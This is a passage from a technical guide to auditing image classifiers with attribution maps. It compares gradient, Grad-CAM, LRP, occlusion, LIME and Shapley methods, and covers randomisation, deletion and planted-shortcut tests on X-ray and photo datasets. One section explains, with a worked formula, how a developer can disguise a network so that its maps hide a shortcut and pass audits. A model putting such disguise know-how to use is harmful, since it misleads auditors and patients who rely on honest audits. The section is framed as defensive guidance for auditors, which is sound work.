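Averaging the gradients can also mislead if more complex layers follow. Suppose a feature map has two cells with activations of 2 and 1, and the gradients are −1 and 3. The first cell contributes −2 and the second 3. But the average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM gives the cells scores of 2 and 1 and highlights the first, even though it lowered the logit. A variant called HiResCAM avoids this by multiplying each activation by its own gradient.

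Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit and divides it among the units of the previous layer, then divides each unit's share among the units before it, and so on back to the pixels. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) gives the basic rule as

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the share that unit j has received, aᵢ is the activation of unit i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between them. Each unit passes its share back in proportion to what the earlier units contributed to it. The fraction becomes unstable when the denominator is close to zero, so one variant adds a small constant to the denominator. Another variant gives extra weight to positive contributions.

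The result can depend on how a network computes its output. For inputs that are zero or positive, these two small networks both compute max(t, s):

A: ReLU(t) + ReLU(s − t)
B: ReLU(s) + ReLU(t − s)

The basic rule gives the tag 1 and the shape 0 in both networks. If only positive contributions count, network A still gives 1 and 0, but network B gives 0.2 and 0.8. An auditor could therefore reach opposite conclusions about two networks that always make the same predictions. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrated the problem with another pair of equivalent networks, but Sarpong and Commey (2026) accept in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the standard rules avoid it for some architectures. Either way, an LRP map is hard to interpret unless the auditor reports which rule was used for each layer.

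### Methods that need only the output

Occlusion works on any classifier that an auditor can query. The auditor covers one patch p of the image at a time and records how much the score falls:

φₚ = f(x) − f(x with p covered)

Removing the tag lowers the toy classifier's score from 1 to 0.8, so the tag's attribution is 0.2. Removing the shape leaves the score at 1, so the shape's attribution is 0. The attributions add up to 0.2, far less than the total score of 1, because each feature can largely replace the other.

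The main weakness of occlusion is that it can miss redundant evidence. For example, most regions of a typical NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital. Covering one of them would leave all the others visible, so the map could be almost blank even though the network recognised the hospital with near certainty. Occlusion can also make an unimportant region appear important, because a grey square in the middle of a lung is unlike anything in the training data, and the square itself may change the network's output.

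LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, covers several parts of the image at once. The auditor divides the image into segments of similar pixels, blanks random combinations of segments, and fits a linear model to the resulting scores by minimising

Σ π(z) [f(x_z) − (φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + …)]² + penalty

Here zᵢ is 1 if segment i is visible and 0 if it is blank, x_z is the altered image, and π(z) gives more weight to images closer to the original. The penalty favours explanations with few segments.

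The toy classifier has only four such images, with scores of 1 (both features visible), 1 (only the tag), 0.8 (only the shape) and 0 (neither). If all four count equally and there is no penalty, LIME attributes 0.6 to the tag and 0.4 to the shape. If the weights are 1 for the intact image, 0.5 for each image with one feature hidden and 0.1 for the image with both hidden, the attributions are 0.36 and 0.16. If the image with both hidden has no weight, they are 0.2 and 0, as with occlusion. LIME's attributions therefore depend on a weighting that most readers of a map never see. They also depend on the segments, since a token that shares a segment with part of the shoulder cannot get a separate attribution.

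Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. The auditor starts from the baseline, adds the features one by one, and records how much each raises the score when it arrives. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of features that do not include i, |S| is the number of features in S, and d is the total number of features. In the toy classifier, if the tag comes first, it adds 1 and the shape adds nothing. If the shape comes first, it adds 0.8 and the tag adds 0.2. The averages over the two orders are 0.6 for the tag and 0.4 for the shape.

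Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's score for every combination of features. For 49 regions, that is about 563 trillion queries, so auditors randomly sample feature orders or combinations instead. A common version, KernelSHAP, is LIME with a particular weighting and no penalty, and it gives exact Shapley values if it includes every combination.

The results also depend on what replaces a missing feature. Some versions fill it in with values that are likely in the data given the features that are present. Suppose a network uses only the tag, but the tag and the shape always occur together in the data. The shape alone then implies the tag and raises the score just as much, so the shape gets half the credit even though the network never uses it. An auditor who wants to know what the network uses should replace missing features with baseline values instead.

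### Different answers to different questions

The table lists the compute each method requires, the resolution of its map, and the score it gives the toy classifier. The first five methods require access to the model's weights.

| Method | Cost per map | Resolution | Tag | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 forward and backward pass | Pixel | 1 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 1 forward and backward pass per noisy copy, often 50 | Pixel | 0.76 to 0.92 | 0.08 to 0.24 |
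| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes per baseline | Pixel | 1 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward and part of a backward pass | Cell, often 32 by 32 pixels | Highlighted | Not highlighted |
| LRP | 1 forward and backward pass | Pixel | 0.2 or 1 | 0.8 or 0 |
| Occlusion | 1 query per patch, or 196 for patches of 16 by 16 pixels | Patch | 0.2 | 0 |
| LIME | Hundreds or thousands of queries | Segment | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.4 |
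| Shapley values | Thousands of queries with sampling | Region | 0.6 | 0.4 |

These numbers are all valid, but they measure different things. Occlusion measures how much this image's score would fall if only the tag were removed. Integrated gradients measure which feature drives the score as the whole image gradually appears. Shapley values measure how much a feature adds on average when features are added in random order. Sundararajan and colleagues compared their method with Shapley values on the similar function min(x₁, x₂), where the two also disagree, and wrote that it "seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

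Auditors often have a more specific question, which makes the choice of method less subjective. To find out whether the model would make the same prediction without the tag, the auditor can occlude the tag. The score falls to 0.8, which changes the prediction if the decision threshold is 0.9 but not if it is 0.5. To find out whether the tag alone is enough for a full score, the auditor can blank everything else, and finds that it is. Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't directly answer either question.

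Explanation methods also often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that such disagreement is informative about the model only if the methods use the same baseline and remove features in the same way.

### Choosing the baseline input

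Integrated gradients multiply each pixel's score by the difference between that pixel and the baseline, so any pixel that matches the baseline gets an attribution of exactly zero. With a black baseline, a common default, black pixels always get zero. This is a serious problem for chest X-rays, where air is dark and metal is bright. A collapsed lung leaves a dark area of air in the chest, so the map would understate this sign of disease and favour a metal token.

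In the toy classifier, a baseline can hide a shortcut completely. If the baseline is (1, 0), with the tag but no object, its score is already 1, so there is no difference in score to attribute and both features get 0. A baseline can easily include a shortcut by accident. If most training images have a tag in the same corner, a baseline that averages all of them contains a faint tag too. A baseline made by blurring the image keeps broad areas of colour and brightness, so it hides any shortcut based on them.

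Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero and no recognisable content, such as a black image or random noise. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, tested several baselines on a ResNet-50 and a transformer, with photos of everyday objects, pets and flowers. One of their measures replaces the highest-scoring pixels first and tracks the probability of the correct class, which should fall quickly if the map is faithful. The average area under the resulting probability curve, where lower is better, was 0.264 with a black baseline, 0.127 with a single noise baseline, and 0.090 with the average of 16 noise baselines.

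More elaborate baselines and paths, which the researchers built with image-generating models, did no better overall than a single noise image. Kavak and Wachinger devised the averaging method themselves and did not test it on medical images, but it is easy to try because it needs no extra model or data. Its main drawback is computing time, since 16 baselines with 100 steps each require 1,600 gradient calculations per image.

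Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values all require the auditor to fill the covered areas with something, and the choice can affect the result. For example, a black patch over a black area changes nothing. *Learn to Rank* (2026) evaluates methods with black, average and blurred replacements and reports the mean, so that no single replacement decides the result. An auditor should also look at the separate maps, since a region that seems important with only one replacement may be an artefact of that replacement.

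### Displaying the scores

Many maps show only the size of a score, not its sign. Sundararajan and colleagues instead coloured positive scores green and negative ones red when they examined a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. A map without signs would have highlighted the whole of each lesion, but theirs showed positive scores at the edges and negative scores inside, which suggested that the network relied on the boundaries.

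Keeping or dropping the signs also affects tests of the maps. For the plain gradient, Kavak and Wachinger got better results with signs when they removed the highest-scoring pixels, but without signs when they started from an empty image and added those pixels first.

A colour image has three scores per pixel, one for each colour channel, which software usually combines into one. If a network responds to a reddish tint, the red, green and blue scores might be 3, −3 and 0. Their sum is 0, so the tint disappears from the map. Adding the absolute values gives 6 but loses the scores' signs.

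Most software also rescales each map so that its highest score gets the brightest colour. A region that contributes 0.02 to the logit in one map can then look exactly like a region that contributes 10 in another. Printing the unscaled total next to each map prevents this error. Enlarging a Grad-CAM grid is also misleading, because it produces smooth patches that seem to follow an object's outline, even though each grid cell has only one value.

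### What a map leaves out

An attribution map shows which parts of an image influenced the network's output, but not which visual property mattered, because colour, texture and shape occupy the same pixels. If a map highlights a red square in the corner, the network may be responding to the colour, the sharp edges, or any object in that position. These possibilities need different fixes, and the auditor can't tell from the map which one is correct.

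The ambiguity is most dangerous when the map looks reassuring. The differences in contrast and sharpness that COVID-19 networks pick up affect the lungs as much as the edges of the image. A network that relied on these differences could therefore produce a map centred on the lungs, and a radiologist might take that map as evidence that the network detects disease.

A map also can't directly show a feature that is missing from the image, even if its absence caused the error. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows and put a red square in the corner of training images that contained sheep. The network then often classified sheep without the square as cows. For one of these errors, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep, so its map didn't indicate that the square was missing.

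Bacha and George found the cause by computing maps for training images instead. They first identified the training images that most influenced the wrong prediction by comparing how each image and the test image would change the network's weights. They then computed the gradient of that influence with respect to the training image's pixels, which highlighted the red square.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a similar experiment, in which a network learned to associate a white square in the corner with cars. On images with the square, the highest score was in that corner 96% of the time for the gradient and 100% for Grad-CAM. On images without the square, the figures were 56% and 92%. The book concludes that Grad-CAM is the better detector when the shortcut is not visible. The map can thus highlight where a missing shortcut appeared in training,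 but an auditor would see only a highlighted patch of empty background and would need the training images to find out what belonged there.

If the auditor already suspects a feature, the baseline can include it. For a toy image with no tag and a shape of 0.8, the baseline can be the same image with a tag, (1, 0.8). Integrated gradients then give the tag a score of −0.2, meaning that its absence lowered the output by 0.2. Pasting a tag into the image and comparing the two outputs gives the same number with much less work.

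### Which methods to combine

An auditor who can see only a model's outputs can start with occlusion, using at least two patch sizes and two kinds of replacement. Shapley values for a grid of 49 regions are a useful second step. Each random order takes 49 queries, so 100 orders take about 4,900. A region with a low occlusion score and a high Shapley value is probably interchangeable with another region, like the shape in the toy classifier. The auditor can check this by covering both at once. If queries are limited, the auditor can cover pairs or groups of suspicious regions instead of computing Shapley values, which takes fewer queries.

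An auditor who has the weights can add Grad-CAM for a quick overview and integrated gradients, averaged over several noise baselines, for detail. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation in a study with 166 participants. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that passes only positive signals back through each ReLU. It did best on mathematical measures of quality, but Grad-CAM was most helpful to participants judging the classifier.

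Guided backpropagation is also a poor choice because, more fundamentally, its maps barely depend on the class being explained. When Kavak and Wachinger changed the class, the maps had a similarity of 0.98, where 1 means identical. Randomisation tests, which replace a network's weights with random ones, expose the same kind of defect. Kavak and Wachinger did not test SmoothGrad, LRP, occlusion, LIME, Shapley values or Grad-CAM on its own, so their results do not show whether averaged integrated gradients are better than those methods. It is therefore sensible to confirm a finding with occlusion, which measures the output directly. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) similarly recommends trying several baselines, checking that the scores add up, and comparing the results with occlusion.

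The choice of attribution method depends as much on the suspected fault as on the level of access. For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network on birds in front of sky and dogs in front of bamboo, and tested 15 attribution methods on it. They compared the maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the background. On a scale where 1 means identical, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. A more generous comparison, which took into account how each method scored the background on its own, gave 0.78 to 0.98. Most methods can reveal a large background shortcut, so one that needs little computation, such as Grad-CAM, is a reasonable choice.

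To detect a small token near the edge of an image, the auditor should use a finer map, from integrated gradients or occlusion with small patches. If the suspected shortcut is dark, the baseline should not be black. If the shortcut appears in many places, like the features that identify a hospital, the auditor should cover many regions at the same time.

Some faults are hard to find with attribution maps of test images. Adebayo and colleagues trained one network with 10% of the training images mislabeled and another with the correct labels, then compared the two networks' maps for the mislabeled images. The maps were very similar for every attribution method, so they could not be relied on to find the errors. An auditor who suspects wrong labels should look at the training data. An auditor who suspects that a property of the whole image, such as contrast, affects the prediction should change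 that property and record how the prediction responds.

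## Testing whether the maps can be trusted

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, and plausible if it matches what a person expects to see. Auditors need faithfulness, but plausibility is much easier to check, since anyone can see whether a map highlights the lungs. The cases that matter most to an audit are those where a faithful map is implausible. For example, if a pneumonia network relies on a metal token in the X-ray, a faithful map highlights the token and looks wrong to a radiologist. An auditor who instead trusts an unfaithful map because it highlights the lungs will approve the network.

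### Agreement with radiologists

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tests how well seven attribution methods agree with radiologists. The researchers trained networks to detect ten findings on chest X-rays, such as an enlarged heart, and computed maps with methods including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion. Two radiologists outlined each finding on the test images. A separate group independently outlined the same findings, which showed how closely experts agree with each other.

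One measure of agreement was intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. If a map's highlighted region contains a whole lesion but is four times its size, the IoU is 0.25. The other measure, the hit rate, is the share of images in which the map's highest-scoring pixel falls inside the outline.

Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best, but on average its IoU was 26.6% worse than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where the IoU was 76.2% worse. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, Grad-CAM beat the radiologists by 56.1%. It did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Saporta and colleagues suspect this is because software stretches Grad-CAM's grid of 14 by 14 cells over an image about 2,000 pixels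 wide.

These figures cover only images in which the network had correctly detected the finding, but they still do not show whether the maps are faithful. A map can disagree with the radiologists because it faithfully shows that an accurate network relies on a shortcut. It can also disagree because it is unfaithful, even though the network relies on the disease, and an auditor might then reject a good network. Saporta and colleagues conclude that poor agreement does not show whether the network or the map is at fault.

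High agreement is just as ambiguous. The heart is in roughly the same place on every frontal X-ray, so a method that always highlighted the middle of the chest would overlap well with the outline of an enlarged heart without using the network.

The result for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, is the most relevant to shortcuts because these devices include chest drains. The network detected support devices very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's highest score fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases, compared with a hit rate above 90% for the radiologists. Either the coarse map locates thin objects poorly, or the network partly recognises devices by other features that accompany them. In both cases, an auditor who looks for a highlighted drain could easily fail to notice that a network relies on drains.

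### The randomisation test

A tester can check whether a map depends on the network at all, instead of comparing it with an expert's opinion. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a simple way to do this. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the tester destroys that learning.

The tester first computes maps for a set of images with the trained network. She then replaces the last layer's weights with random numbers and computes the maps again. She works back through the earlier layers in the same way until no learned weights are left. At each stage she measures how similar the new maps are to the originals. She can also randomise one layer at a time, leaving the others intact, to see which layers a method depends on.

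In a related test, the tester randomly shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of those labels. This network does no better than chance on new images, because the shuffled labels have nothing to do with what the images show. If its maps look like those of the normal network, the maps can't be explaining how images relate to labels.

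Adebayo and colleagues ran these tests on Inception v3, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and clothing. When they randomised the weights, the maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially. The maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same, and so did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the scores from guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. These maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network.

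With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the signs of the scores quickly became unrelated to the original ones. The outline survives because this method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline input. With a black baseline and random gradients of similar size, a pixel with brightness 0.9 gets a score about nine times as large as a pixel with brightness 0.1. The image therefore remains visible in the map regardless of what the network has learned. An auditor who uses integrated gradients should look at the signs of the scores as well as their sizes.

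*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test with eight methods and found that those that leave the gradients unmodified all react to randomisation. In their 2020 paper on debugging, Adebayo and colleagues randomised VGG-16, another ImageNet network. Guided backpropagation and several related methods, including one variant of LRP, again failed to react to changes in the later layers. These methods all alter the backward pass and favour positive contributions.

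### Why guided backpropagation reproduces the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out the reason mathematically. They started with a small network that has random filters w₁, w₂, … in its convolutional layer, then a ReLU, and then a linear layer with random weights v₁, v₂, … for the class. For a patch y of the image, a filter is active if w·y is greater than 0. The two methods compute the following sums over the active filters:

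plain gradient: v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …
guided backpropagation: max(v₁, 0)w₁ + max(v₂, 0)w₂ + …

The filters are random, but the active ones are not a random selection, since each of them points at least slightly in the direction of the patch. If the filter weights have a standard normal distribution, the active filters average out to

0.8 × y/‖y‖

which is a scaled copy of the patch. In the plain gradient, the weights v are negative as often as they are positive, so the copies cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative weights, so the copies add up. Over all the patches, the result is approximately the original image, whichever class the tester asks about.

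The approximation improves with the number of filters. On a colour image, about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels are enough for an error below 0.1. Nie and colleagues extended the argument to deeper random networks. The proof does not apply directly to trained networks, because their weights are not random. But in a trained VGG-16, the maps from guided backpropagation were also nearly the same for different classes.

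### What passing and failing mean

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the result of a randomisation test depends on the images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network's map may highlight it, and a trained network's map should too. The maps are then similar even if the method works perfectly.

They therefore designed tasks in which the right map should differ from a random network's map. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digit images, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the added shape. In another, they combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in their examples, and its maps clearly differed from those of random networks.

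The evidence consists of example maps rather than similarity scores, but it shows that guided backpropagation can be informative on some tasks. An auditor can run the randomisation test on the network under audit, with her own images, without settling whether the method is good in general. If the maps hardly change, they would have looked much the same whatever the network had learned, so they are not evidence about this network, even if they happen to be right.

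Passing the test proves much less than failing it. Sarpong and Commey call passing necessary but not sufficient. For example, a method that used the network's weights only to seed a random-number generator would pass easily, but its maps would be worthless.

The result also depends on how the tester measures similarity. For example, one map might score three regions 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, while another scores the same regions 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0. Their cosine similarity, a common measure on which 1 means that the scores are proportional, is 0.99. Their rank correlation, which compares only the order of the regions, is −0.5. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) found the same problem in a vision transformer for medical images. After full randomisation, the model's built-in maps still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, but the top tenth of patches overlapped by only 10.9%, about what would be expected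 by chance.

Recent studies still use the test, but more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* reports a rank correlation and a comparison of local edge directions, but deliberately omits the structural similarity index (SSIM), which the original study used. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges shortcomings of randomising from the last layer backwards and treats the test as a complementary check. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes a variant that makes the results more stable by averaging them over noisy copies of each image.

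### Deletion tests and retraining

In a deletion test, such as the one Kavak and Wachinger used to compare baselines, the tester replaces the highest-scoring pixels first and records how quickly the class score falls. A small area under the score curve is good. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the highest-scoring pixels first, so a large area is good.

In the toy classifier max(t, s), with a tag of 1 and a shape of 0.8, deleting the tag first gives outputs of 1, 0.8 and 0, while deleting the shape first gives 1, 1 and 0. The areas under these curves are 0.65 and 0.75. A lower area is better, so maps that rank the tag above the shape do better on the test. The gradient, occlusion and Shapley values all rank the tag first and get the same result, although their scores for the shape are 0, 0 and 0.4 respectively. A deletion test therefore checks the order of the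 scores but not their size.

The main objection, as with occlusion, is that the altered images are unlike anything in the training data, so the holes themselves may lower the score. The test could then favor maps whose deletions disrupt the image most. Deleting the same number of random pixels for comparison only partly helps, because random pixels are usually more scattered than the pixels a map ranks highest.

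Hooker and colleagues addressed this objection in 2019 by combining deletion with retraining. The tester deletes the highest-scoring pixels from all the training and test images, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. The new network has been trained on images with missing pixels, so a drop in accuracy means that the deleted pixels contained information about the label that the remaining pixels lack.

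However, retraining produces a different network from the one under audit. Suppose that both the tag and the shape predict the label, but the audited network uses only the tag. After the tester deletes the tags, the new network learns to use the shape and is just as accurate. A map that correctly highlighted the tag would then score poorly. Retraining measures what information the images contain rather than what the audited network uses. It also requires the training data and a separate training run for each combination of method and amount of deletion.

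Deletion tests without retraining ranked methods inconsistently in a 2020 study by Tomsett and colleagues, cited by Adebayo and colleagues. Different kinds of test can also give conflicting results. In *qZACH-ViT*, two methods did well when the researchers altered the images, but their maps from before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity close to 1. The researchers did not reject these methods, because the most highlighted patches did change, but they did not accept the good scores without question either.

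### Planted faults in backgrounds and labels

A tester who plants a fault in a network knows what a faithful map should highlight. For example, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network in 2020 on pictures of birds in front of sky and dogs in front of bamboo. It was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo alone, so it had learned to use the background.

The researchers compared maps by SSIM, which measures how alike two images look in brightness, contrast and local structure. It is close to 0 for two random images and 1 for identical ones. In the more generous of their two comparisons, they computed each method's map for the background without an animal and then set the animal's area to zero. Every method scored at least 0.78. These high scores mean that adding an animal had little effect on the map, but they do not show how a network without the fault would have scored.

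Wrong labels were much harder to detect. The network trained with some wrong labels was 88% accurate on test images. Across all methods, the similarity between its maps for the mislabelled images and those of the correctly trained network ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. A likely reason is that a network that has learned to call a particular dog a bird still has to recognise that dog, so the same pixels matter in both networks. The map shows which pixels matter, but not whether the network learned the right label for them.

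Maps can also look reasonable when the network was never trained for the task. The researchers computed gradient maps for pictures of clothing with one network trained on clothing and another trained on handwritten digits. The two networks' maps had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.70, but the rank correlation between their pixel scores was 0.001. A person comparing the maps by eye could easily have concluded that the two networks worked alike.

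### Planted tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether maps help an auditor who does not know which shortcut to look for. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. They also trained networks without a planted shortcut. To confirm which networks relied on a shortcut, they added it to other images and checked whether the prediction changed.

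The measures compare maps by SSIM, written here as S. Let F be the faulty network's map, N the normal network's map, and G an ideal map that highlights only the tag:

known shortcut: S(F with tag, G)
unknown shortcut: S(F without tag, N without tag)
false alarm: S(N with tag, F with tag)
false alarm against the ideal map: S(N with tag, G)

The known-shortcut score should be high, because the faulty network's map should highlight the tag when it is present. The unknown-shortcut score should be low, because if the faulty and normal networks have the same maps for images without a tag, an auditor who has only such images gets no warning. The false-alarm scores should also be low, because the normal network does not use the tag and its map should not highlight it. The table gives the averages for the tag.

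| Images | Method | Known shortcut | Unknown shortcut | False alarm | False alarm against ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Hand | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Hand | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Hand | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Knee | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Knee | SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
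| Knee | Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Knee | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Dogs | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Dogs | Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The known-shortcut scores are mostly moderate to high, so the maps usually highlight a tag that the network relies on. Guided backpropagation has the best scores here even though it fails the randomisation test. This fits Yona and Greenfeld's finding that the method can be accurate on some tasks.

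Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the unknown-shortcut scores that the maps do not alert an auditor to a shortcut she doesn't know about. The evidence is less clear than this conclusion suggests. On the paper's own scale, scores from 0.2 to 0.4 mean only weak similarity, and every method except guided backpropagation scored between 0.32 and 0.42. The faulty network's maps therefore did differ from the normal network's. The comparison lacks a baseline, such as the similarity between the maps of two normal networks trained separately.

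The conclusion is still right in practice, for the simpler reason that an auditor usually has no normal network to compare with, and an image without a tag has nothing in the corner for the map to highlight. The researchers used a black baseline for integrated gradients, so any black part of the empty corner scored exactly zero. The faulty network also presumably uses the bones to tell the untagged age groups apart, so a faithful map of an untagged hand may well highlight the bones. In the paper's user study, participants who did not know about the shortcut did not reliably reject the faulty networks either.

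The maps missed the blurred background even when it was present, with known-shortcut scores for blur between 0.13 and 0.35. Blur is spread over a large area and consists of missing detail, whereas many attribution methods respond most strongly to edges. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 why this happens in a network with a single convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are on, and that pattern is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge. Blurring removes the edges that would have made the background stand out in the map. However, an appendix to the 2022 paper also lists much higher scores for blur on the hand X-rays, from 0.49 to 0.92, under a name that the paper does not define.

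False alarms are a more serious problem for auditors who do find a highlighted tag. A tag is bright and has sharp edges, so it can stand out in a map even if the network ignores it. Comparing the known-shortcut score with the false-alarm score against the ideal map is useful because both measure how closely a map matches one that highlights only the tag. For integrated gradients on hand X-rays, the faulty network scored 0.67 and the normal one 0.46, the largest difference in the table. For the gradient on dogs, the normal network scored higher than the faulty one, 0.76 against 0.71, so an auditor can't tell from a highlighted tag whether the network relies on it.

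The study did not include Grad-CAM, occlusion, LIME or Shapley values. Occlusion should produce fewer false alarms of this kind, because covering a tag that the network doesn't use barely changes the score unless the cover itself has an effect.

### Finding an absent shortcut in the training images

An auditor who has the training images can look for a shortcut in the place where the network learned it. In training feature attribution, the method with which Bacha and George found the red square in their sheep images in 2025, the influence of a training image z on a misclassified test image x is

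c(z, x) = g(z)·g(x) / (‖g(z)‖ ‖g(x)‖)

Here g(z) is the direction in which the network's error on z changes fastest as its weights change, and g(x) is the same for x. If c is positive, a small training step that reduces the error on z also reduces the error on x. If it is negative, the step makes the error on x worse. The score of each pixel in the training image is the rate at which c changes with it:

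φᵢ = ∂c(z, x)/∂zᵢ

Bacha and George averaged these scores over noisy copies of the training image, as in SmoothGrad. The resulting map shows which parts of a training image mattered for a particular prediction. When a training image contained both a person and a dog, the map highlighted whichever of the two appeared in the test image.

The test used a small network and a standard collection of small photographs. The researchers kept only the highest-scoring pixels of an influential image, replaced the rest with the average colour, trained the network on the result for a single step, and measured the error on the test image. Keeping the highest-scoring 20% of pixels reduced the error by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% increased it by 0.083. The difference was no longer statistically clear when they kept 70%. Both versions had the same proportion of pixels replaced, so the unfamiliar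 look of the images is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

In the sheep experiment, the maps also gave the red square more weight as the researchers put it in a larger share of the training images. This is good evidence that the method can reveal a shortcut that is missing from the test image. But the researchers compared it with Grad-CAM on the test image, and an ordinary attribution map of a training image with the square might have revealed the shortcut too. The new method's main advantage is that it identifies which of many thousands of training images the auditor should look at. Since its output is still a map of pixels, it may have the same trouble with blur as other maps.

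### When the developer shapes the explanation

All of these tests assume that nobody built the network to mislead the auditor. A developer who wants to pass an audit could alter a network so that its maps reveal no problems while its predictions stay practically the same. Adebayo and colleagues cite several studies from 2019 and 2020 showing that explanations are easy to manipulate, including work by Heo, Dombrowski, Anders and Slack, each with colleagues.

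Manipulation is possible because real images are a tiny fraction of all possible images, and a developer can change how a network behaves on the rest without affecting its predictions on real ones. Let t be the brightness of a tag, and let p and q be two neighbouring pixels in the lung that have the same value in every real X-ray. Compare two models:

honest: f = t
disguised: g = t + 50(p − q)

On real X-rays p − q is 0, so the models always give the same score, and both rely entirely on the tag. The honest model's gradient map highlights the tag. In the disguised model, the gradient is 1 for the tag, 50 for p and −50 for q. After the software rescales the map, the tag has only 2% of the maximum brightness, so the model seems to rely on the lung.

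The tests above do not expose this disguise. The misleading gradients come from the model's weights, so they disappear when a tester randomises the weights, and the method passes the randomisation test. A deletion test even supports the false map. If p and q are both 0.5, blanking p lowers the score by 25, whereas blanking a tag with a brightness of 1 lowers it by only 1. Blanking p causes the large drop because it makes p and q unequal, which they never are in a real X-ray.

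Methods that use only the network's output, such as LIME, occlusion and Shapley values, have a similar weakness. They rely on images with blanked areas, and a network can learn to recognise these images. It could then use a shortcut on real images but rely on harmless features when areas are blanked.

An auditor can make such manipulation much harder by computing the maps herself instead of accepting the developer's, and by not announcing the methods and images in advance. Manipulation that works against one method may fail against another. In the example, covering a whole region of lung containing both p and q leaves the score unchanged, while covering the tag lowers it. The auditor should also check that she is examining the network in use, for example by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights.

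Auditors can best protect themselves by using realistic images. If the auditor removes the tag and fills the gap with matching background, a network can't easily distinguish the edited image from a real one, and the disguised model's score falls from 1 to 0. Errors on unedited images are even harder to hide, because a disguise that preserves the model's predictions also preserves the wrong ones.

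## Finding patterns across a whole dataset

Before an auditor can remove a suspect feature from an image, she has to suspect it. Looking through a sample of attribution maps can reveal a common shortcut but easily misses a rare one. Suppose that 1% of a class's images carry a shortcut. The probability that 50 randomly chosen maps include at least one of these images is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

and it takes 299 maps to raise the probability to 95%. An auditor might also dismiss a single odd map as noise. If she becomes suspicious only after seeing the same oddity three times, she needs about 630 maps for a 95% chance, and that covers only one class.

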